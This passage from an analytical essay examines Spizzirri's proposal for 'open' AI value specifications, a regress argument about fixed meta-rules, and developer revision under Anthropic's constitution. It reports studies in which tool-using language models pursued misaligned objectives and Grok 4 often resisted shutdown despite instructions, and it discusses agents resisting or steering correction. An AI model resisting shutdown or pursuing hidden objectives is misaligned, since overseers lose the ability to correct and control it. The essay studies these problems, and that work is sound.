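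According to Spizzirri, the three problems are worse together because the remedy for each depends on something that another rules out. For example, richer data about people's choices would help with Hume's problem only if those choices reflected consistent values. He acknowledges that this doesn't prove every closed method must fail. He also cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, who found that language models given tools and independence pursued misaligned objectives more often than ordinary evaluations had suggested. That finding fits his view but doesn't show that an open system would have behaved better.

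### What an open specification leaves undefined

Spizzirri wants an open specification, in which a system's objective and concepts would change through its dealings with people, the consequences of its actions and its part in moral discussion. Retraining a model more often would not be enough, because it would still optimise for a fixed target between updates. Continuous learning towards the same objective would not be enough either. He thinks an open specification would probably require a community of agents rather than a single supervisor. He compares the process to a child's moral development, which adults can observe and correct when it goes wrong.

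The proposal lacks an account of which experiences should change the system's values, and by how much. Suppose a group of users convinces such a system that consent requires only a signature. They may have taught it something or they may have manipulated it. Either way, its values will have responded to the people around it. Spizzirri lists resistance to manipulation among the properties an open system must have, but leaves open how to tell healthy development from drift. Bob's case raised the same difficulty, since he was glad of his conversion after it happened.

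The comparison with children is also of limited help. Parents can step in because for years they are stronger and better informed than the child, and because they share a human nature with it. Neither would be true of people overseeing a very capable machine. Whoever monitors the machine will also need standards for judging its development, and those standards could themselves become closed. Spizzirri considers this the deepest question his paper leaves open, and he grants some force to the objection that "open specification" is only a placeholder for a solution.

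### Why something always stays fixed

Suppose a designer fills this gap by adding a rule, R₁, for revising the agent's goal. If R₁ never changes, the agent has a fixed meta-goal, as Dewey's does. If R₁ can change, either a further rule R₂ determines how, or the change is arbitrary. The designer can add R₃ and R₄, but a real program is finite, so the series has to end. Letting the program rewrite all of its own code doesn't avoid this, because it can only rewrite itself by running the code it has at the time. Its first version, its inputs and any random numbers it uses determine every later version.

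Spizzirri himself uses a version of this regress against the idea of giving a machine meta-preferences, which are preferences about how to resolve conflicts between ordinary values. He argues that meta-preferences are values too and conflict in the same way, so the series either stops at an arbitrary choice or never stops. The same reasoning applies to his own proposal, because an open system will revise its concepts in some ways and not in others, and something about how its makers built it will determine which.

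The regress argument is sound, but it establishes little about how an agent will behave. It resembles the observation in the first section that any rule-following behaviour fits some fixed function of the agent's history. A fixed procedure can produce different results over time. A parliament can keep the same voting procedure for two hundred years and still repeal every law it started with. The procedure alone would not be enough to predict the laws, because they also depend on who votes and what happens in the country.

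These agents differ in how many goals their fixed part allows. The drone could aim only for the house, the office or a mixture of the two. AssistanceZero could aim for any of 10^400 houses, but only for houses. Petersen's standard of coherence allows almost any goal that doesn't contradict itself. A less restrictive standard lets an agent recover from more of its designers' mistakes, but it also gives the designers less assurance about where the agent will end up. Unlike the drone, a coherence reasoner might correct an error that nobody had foreseen, or it might turn into Gibbard's Caligula.

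### Revision by the developers

The regress applies to the agent's own rules, but people can change those rules without following them. The engineer who found out about the borrowed car wanted to replace figures that the drone's program would never have led it to question. One could repeat the argument by treating the people and the machine as one larger system, but the regress would then end in human judgement, where most designers would want it to end. This works only if people notice what is wrong and the agent neither resists the change nor steers it, as the child steered its parents.

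Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes the character and values it wants them to have. The company expects that parts of the text will turn out to be mistaken and intends to revise it as its understanding improves. It also asks current models for their views on the document, so a model can argue for a change, but the company decides whether to make it.

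The constitution encourages the models to approach moral questions as open ones, without committing to a single theory, but it asks them to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI during the present period of development. Anthropic doesn't want this priority to depend on whether the models accept its reasons. Carey's shutdown module and Nayebi's weights are based on a similar idea, that designers can leave more of an agent's values open if its acceptance of correction is secure.

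In Spizzirri's terms, revision by developers is still periodic closure, because a model works from one version of its training until the developers produce another. He accepts closed specifications for tools that people monitor closely, but objects to them for autonomous systems whose abilities grow faster than people can update the specification. Revision by developers can therefore work only if they find and correct serious errors before those errors do great harm.

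It also requires models that accept correction, which a published document can only state as an aim. In the experiments Thorstad describes, Grok 4 often resisted shutdown even after being told to comply.
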